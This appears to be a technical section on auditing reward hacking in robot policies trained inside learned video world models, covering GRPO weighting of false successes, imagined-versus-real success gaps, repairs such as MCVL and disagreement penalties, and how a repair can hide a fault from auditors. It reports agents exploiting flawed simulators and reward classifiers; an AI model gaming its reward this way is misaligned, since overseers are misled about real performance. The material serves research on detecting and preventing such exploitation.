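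The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives a rare false success a lot of influence. It runs several imagined attempts from the same starting point, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of eight attempts falsely succeeds and the others fail, the false success gets a weight of +2.47, whereas each success gets only +0.35 when seven of eight attempts really succeed. As the policy shifts towards the false success, its actions become less like those in the world model's training data, so the model's predictions get worse.

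Long rollouts give the policy more chances to exploit the classifier's errors. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts an attempt as successful as soon as the classifier detects success. If the classifier wrongly reported success on 0.5 per cent of frames, and these errors were independent, 72 per cent of failed attempts lasting 256 frames would count as successes. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real share would be lower, but it would still rise with the length of the rollout.

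### The gap between imagined and real success

To detect this, the auditor saves the policy at regular checkpoints during training and measures its success rate twice, once in the world model and once in the real environment. The warning sign is a widening gap, as in this invented example:

| Checkpoint | Success in the world model | Real success | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 40% | 2 |
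| 1 | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 2 | 68% | 52% | 16 |
| 3 | 80% | 47% | 33 |

Most of the early improvement is real. But between checkpoints 1 and 2, the policy's success rate rises 13 points in the world model and only 2 in reality, and after that its real success rate falls. A large but constant gap between the two rates is less alarming, because the world model may make the task too easy for every policy.

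*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known early case. Its agent learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom by practising inside a learned model of the game. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the game, fewer than the 210 achieved by acting at random. It had learned movements that stopped the model's monsters from firing. At a temperature of 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game, because the added randomness made the model's mistakes harder to exploit. Raising the temperature further, to 1.3, reduced survival in the game to 753 steps.

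Jiang and colleagues plotted the success rate during training both in the world model and on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. They label the LIBERO curve "real", although it comes from a simulator. The success rate in the world model could keep rising while the LIBERO rate lagged behind. After they retrained the world model on new data from the improved policy, the curves agreed better.

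Training curves can produce a misleading gap, since the imagined attempts often include exploration noise or start halfway through the task. The auditor should therefore run both tests from the same starting situations, without exploration noise. It also helps to apply the reward classifier to the real videos, because the gap then splits in two:

gap = [ classifier's rate on imagined video − classifier's rate on real video ] + [ classifier's rate on real video − true success rate ]

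If the three rates are 80, 60 and 47 per cent, the world model accounts for 20 points of the gap and the classifier's errors on real video account for the other 13. The auditor also needs enough real attempts, because with only 20, a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of 11 points, and a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance.

Good agreement between the world model and reality before training is not enough. Zhou and colleagues compared success rates in their world model and on a physical robot for two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts per policy and task in each setting. The correlation was 0.97, but six points spread over three tasks can correlate strongly just because some tasks are harder than others. They also made this comparison before optimising a policy inside the world model, and that optimisation can make the two rates diverge.

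### Repairs for training in a learned simulator

Jiang and colleagues make three changes. The world model always receives the first real frame of the episode along with its own latest frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the world model doesn't have to generate the earlier part of the episode. After a first round of training, they run the improved policy in the real environment and retrain the world model on the results.

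Zhou and colleagues extend this approach to robots with several cameras and to longer tasks. They divide a long task into stages and start short imagined rollouts from recorded situations at the beginning of each stage. Every stage has its own reward classifier, so the policy can learn the last stage from rollouts that don't first pass through the earlier ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the rollouts as they are and lower the reward for doubtful video. They generate videos from recorded actions, compare them with the recorded outcomes and train a network to predict how far a generated video departs from reality. The resulting hallucination score, h, lies between 0 and 1, and the policy receives

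new reward = (1 − αh) × original reward

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

| Repair | Where they tested it | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | LIBERO simulator | 40.5% | 69.5% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Physical Franka arm, 90 attempts | 51.1% | 80.0% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Physical Piper arm, 90 attempts | 15.5% | 28.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoboTwin simulator, two tasks | 71.7% | 92.8% |
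| Zhou and colleagues | Physical two-armed robot, six tasks, 120 attempts | 39.2% | 55.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Same physical robot, packing a phone, 20 attempts | 30% | 75% |
| Chen and colleagues | LIBERO simulator, three of its task sets | 48.7% | 63.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Physical G1 robot, two tasks, 40 attempts | 67.5% | 80.0% |

The "before" column describes policies that had only imitated demonstrations and had not exploited an unrepaired simulator. Each improvement therefore combines the benefits of practice and the repair, which only narrower comparisons can separate.

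### How much the repairs contributed

Jiang and colleagues removed one repair at a time on two sets of LIBERO tasks, where the full method raised the success rate from 50.0 to 82.5 per cent. The rate was 79.7 per cent without the rollouts that start near failures, and 77.5 per cent when the world model received the same amount of extra data from the old policy instead of the improved one. Both repairs helped, but removing either one left most of the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a version without both, so each repair may have partly made up for the loss of the other.

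Zhou and colleagues ran something close to a module swap. They kept the starting policy, reward classifier and training method fixed and changed only the environment in which the policy practised. These are the success rates from 256 random starting states in the RoboTwin simulator:

| Where the policy practised | Adjusting a bottle | Clicking a bell |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 70.7% | 72.7% |
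| Ctrl-World, an earlier world model | 76.6% | 78.5% |
| The WoVR world model, adapted to three cameras | 83.2% | 90.6% |
| The WoVR+ world model | 91.8% | 93.8% |
| RoboTwin itself, with no limit on attempts | 94.5% | 98.8% |

This is good evidence that a better world model produces a better policy. The last row suggests that the remaining model errors reduce performance by at most a few points on these tasks, though unlimited practice may account for part of that difference.

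The phone-packing task has four stages and takes about 700 control steps. When the world model imagined the task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Rollouts that started at the beginning of each stage gave estimates closer to reality. But shorter rollouts did not always produce a better policy:

| Imagined practice | Real success in 20 attempts |
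|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| From the beginning, one reward for the whole task | 50% |
| From the beginning, a reward for each stage | 55% |
| From a single late point in the task | 50% |
| From each stage, as often as the policy normally reaches it | 20% |
| From each stage equally often | 75% |

The last two versions used equally short rollouts. One practised the final stage less often, and completed it in only 4 of the 18 attempts that reached it. The other practised all stages equally, and completed the final one in 15 of 16. With 20 attempts per version, the difference between success rates of 55 and 75 per cent could be chance, but the difference between 20 and 75 per cent is unlikely to be. The method also requires someone to define the stages and supply recordings of each one.

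Adding the hallucination score to otherwise identical training raised success on LIBERO from 60.9 to 63.7 per cent. On one of the three task sets, the score reduced success from 64.0 to 61.6 per cent at α = 0.3 but raised it to 66.2 per cent at α = 1. On the physical robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for Chen and colleagues' version of the WoVR method, a difference too small to show which is better.

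The formula suggests one reason for the modest effect. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a false success is the only rewarded attempt in its group, lowering its reward from 1 to 0.7 also shrinks the standard deviation by 30 per cent, so the attempt's weight stays at +2.47. The penalty works only if the group also contains a more believable success, or if the penalty lowers the reward to zero.

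The score seems informative. On 50 short videos that people had labelled, it ranked a hallucinated video above an accurate one 94 per cent of the time. Image quality alone did so 31 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, so an auditor should not treat a sharp picture as evidence of an accurate prediction.

### When the judge is at fault

A more accurate world model does not help if the reward is wrong. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the video world models themselves, and found that two general-purpose video metrics gave high scores to four kinds of bad videos: those where blur or shadow hid the defects, hardly anything moved, the background became simpler, or objects broke the laws of physics while appearing to follow the instruction.

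The replacement is a multimodal language model that first describes the video without seeing the instruction, then checks the description against the task's requirements and looks again at doubtful frames. The reward weights the task at 70 per cent, physics at 20 per cent and image quality at 10 per cent. Because a clear, physically plausible video of a complete failure would otherwise score 0.3, a final rule sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or the video does not show enough to tell.

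Li and colleagues tested this on 60 clips that deserved no reward. Both general-purpose metrics gave all 60 a positive reward. Without the final rule, the new judge gave a positive reward to 48 clips with one language model and 51 with another. Adding the rule cut these numbers to 0 and 3. However, the developers had used the same clips to revise 16 versions of the judge, and an automatic procedure had produced the labels, so this is not an independent retest. The training results are scores on a video benchmark, not robot performance.

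### Penalising uncertain plans

An agent with a planner can apply a similar penalty when it chooses a plan. The developer trains an ensemble of networks and subtracts their disagreement from each plan's score:

penalised score = score − λ × disagreement

In the earlier example, plan A scores 61.19 and plan B scores 62.71, though B is really worth 59.80. If two value networks give 59.5 and 60.5 for the end of plan A, and 59 and 67 for the end of plan B, the standard deviation of their estimates is 0.5 for A and 4 for B. With λ = 1 and the usual discount of 0.970, A's score falls to about 60.7 and B's to about 58.8, so the planner correctly chooses A.

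If the penalty u is at least as large as the score's error for every plan, it also guarantees a limit on the agent's loss. The chosen plan's true value is at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of the truly best plan. That score is at most 2u below the best plan's true value, where u is the penalty on the best plan. The limit therefore depends on how well the agent can estimate the best plan's value, and no longer on how badly it misjudges a strange plan that happened to score well.

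The penalty can make the agent reject good plans when the networks disagree about their value. Suppose plan C has the same early rewards as A and ends in a state worth 66, which the networks value at 58 and 70. Without the penalty, C scores 65.07 and the agent chooses it. With the penalty, C scores 59.25, so the agent chooses A and gives up 5.82 of real return. The extra networks also take more computing power.

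The guarantee fails if the networks agree on a wrong value. Given the results of Berger and colleagues and of Wang, a developer should first check that disagreement among the networks predicts real errors in the agent under repair.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A developer can also penalise plans or policies for departing from behaviour that is well covered by the training data of the agent's learned parts, as the TD-M(PC)² policy constraint does. In *Towards VLA-Dreamer*, Mastouri Kashani, Habekost and Wermter (2026) propose combining short imagined rollouts with a policy that stays near its pre-trained version, but they have not yet published results.

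Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to exploration. Adding separate random noise to each movement in a sequence makes the robot jitter, which can degrade the world model's predictions. They instead added the same noise to the whole sequence, which keeps the movement smooth. The restriction had no obvious drawback in this case. After 50 training updates, the success rate from random starts on the bottle task was 91.8 per cent with shared noise and 74.2 per cent with separate noise. On the bell task, the rates were 93.8 and 86.3 per cent.

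Restricting the policy itself can prevent improvement as well as exploitation. Suppose a safe reference policy earns an observed reward of 10, a genuinely better policy earns 30, and a policy that exploits a flawed reward earns 100. The developer subtracts λ times each policy's distance from the reference. If the better policy is at distance 4, it outscores the reference only when λ is below (30 − 10)/4 = 5. If the exploiting policy is at distance 40, the better policy outscores it only when λ is above (100 − 30)/(40 − 4), or about 1.94, so any λ between 1.94 and 5 makes the better policy score highest. But if the exploiting policy is at distance 5, λ must be above 70, so no value works.

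*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) makes this calculation for four gridworlds, small environments made of square cells. It uses two distance measures and two ways of turning learned values into a policy, with ten training seeds for each. In one world, no seed had a workable λ under any combination. In another, 40 to 100 per cent of seeds did, depending on the combination. In the other two, the share ranged from 0 to 30 per cent and from 0 to 60 per cent. The paper compares three finished policies and does not train new ones with the penalty, so the result shows a limit of this objective but does not measure how often a carefully tuned version would fail in practice.

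### Screening experience before learning from it

The paper's own method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), does not need a safe reference policy. It determines whether the agent should learn from each new transition, which is one step of experience consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

1. The agent starts with a set of transitions in which nobody has exploited the reward, and learns a reward predictor and a value function from them.
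2. For each new transition, it compares the observed reward with the predicted one. If they nearly agree, it accepts the transition.
3. Otherwise, it makes two temporary copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps with the new transition and the other without it.
4. The agent runs both copies and scores them with its current reward predictor and value function, which it keeps fixed during the comparison.
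5. It accepts the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one gridworld, the agent should move a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives a reward of 5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent keeps returning to that cell and moves the box down as a result. Under MCVL, the copy of the agent that learns from the faulty reward moves the box the wrong way, so the current reward predictor and value function give it a lower score. The agent therefore discards the transition containing the faulty reward.

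Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds and on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with ten seeds per task. They gave each robot a false source of reward, such as a sensor fault that gives a bonus for hitting the ground hard. The ordinary agents exploited these rewards, while the MCVL agents performed about as well as agents trained on the correct reward. MCVL training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robot tasks.

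The screening mattered less often than these results suggest. When Opryshko and colleagues removed it and kept the initial reward predictor fixed, the agent still matched the one with the correct reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the gridworlds, though, the agent without screening exploited the reward. In one run with a simulated robot, the agent's predicted return rose far above anything achievable while its real performance collapsed.

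The guarantees depend on how accurately the agent scores the two copies. If each score is within ε of the true intended return, MCVL rejects every transition that would lower this return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. If the agent scores the copies over n steps with the true dynamics, and averages enough runs, then

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

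where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward predictor and the value function. With γ = 0.99, n = 100, a largest reward error of 0.01 and a largest value error of 5, ε is at most 0.63 + 1.83 = 2.46. The agent might then accept a transition that lowers the return by up to 4.9. The limit applies to each decision separately, so many small losses could add up. Like the safe-horizon theorem, it also relies on largest errors, which an auditor can't measure.

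The experiments also used the true dynamics to score the copies in every task, though a learned model worked too in an extra test in the box world. In a gridworld where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL succeeded only with a transition model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. Without any initial training on clean data, it did no better than the ordinary agent. If the reward predictor already predicts high reward for the wrong thing, as it might in the boat-racing game, MCVL will let the agent pursue it. Both underlying agents were model-free, so nobody has yet shown that MCVL protects an agent that plans with a learned world model.

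### The second audit

After the repair, the auditor should repeat the original test to confirm that the known failure is gone, then look for failures the developer didn't know about.

The auditor should run the old and new agents from the same starting states. These need to include states that played no part in the repair and states that the repaired agent reaches by itself, because its changed behaviour can lead it to new places. If the fault appears in none of 60 independent fresh states, its rate could still be about 5 per cent. The auditor also needs to run a new directed search for faults, because new attacks beat the defences added to KataGo.

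**A larger search budget.** A repair may only delay the point at which more search begins to hurt performance, as happened when MuZero was given a perfect simulator in unfamiliar mazes. If the first audit of a TD-MPC2 agent used 512 candidate plans, the second should also try several thousand. For a policy that trained in imagination and has no planner, the equivalent test is to continue training it inside the frozen world model and see whether the checkpoint gap reopens.

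The second audit needs a measure that the developer did not train on. If the developer used a hallucination score to lower rewards, a lower average score is not independent evidence that the repair worked. The auditor could instead use human judgements of the video, or a physical sensor that shows whether the gripper is holding the object. Real return from the fresh states is the most important measure, provided the developer did not use those states to tune the repair.

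| Measure used in the repair | Measure kept apart | Real outcome | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves | Improves | Improves | The repair works under the conditions tested |
| Improves | Improves | Gets worse | The agent has become too cautious and rejects good plans |
| Improves | No change | No change | The repair has removed the warning but not the fault |
| Improves | Improves at the old budget only | Gets worse at the larger budget | The repair has only delayed the exploitation |

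### How a repair can hide the fault

Suppose an auditor flags plan B because the two value networks disagree about its final state, with estimates of 59 and 67. The developer then trains the agent with an added penalty on the squared difference between their estimates. The penalty pushes the lower estimate up and the higher one down by equal amounts, so both can end at 63.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
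|---|---|---|
| Value estimates for the end of plan B | 59 and 67 | 63 and 63 |
| Difference between the networks | 8 | 0 |
| Score of plan B | 62.71 | 62.71 |
| Real return of plan B | 59.80 | 59.80 |
| Score and real return of plan A | 61.19 | 61.19 |

The disagreement has disappeared, but the average estimate is unchanged, and the planner still chooses B. The repair has made matters worse, because a planner that subtracted the disagreement from each score would have chosen A before the repair and would now choose B. Training both networks on real returns from that final state would have moved their estimates towards 60, removing both the disagreement and the fault.

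Opryshko and colleagues saw a related problem in the box world. They tested a version of MCVL that kept the transitions it rejected but replaced their rewards with a large penalty. This worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties also made the temporary copies less likely to exploit the reward. Comparing the copies then no longer showed which new transitions were harmful.

A developer can also weaken a measure without training on it. If the developer tries 20 repairs and keeps the one with the best audit result, that result is likely to overstate how well the repair worked, for the same reason that the highest-scoring plan is usually overrated. The auditor should therefore keep some states and at least one measure hidden until the developer has chosen a final version. If that version fails and the developer uses the results to try again, the next audit needs new states and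 a different hidden measure.
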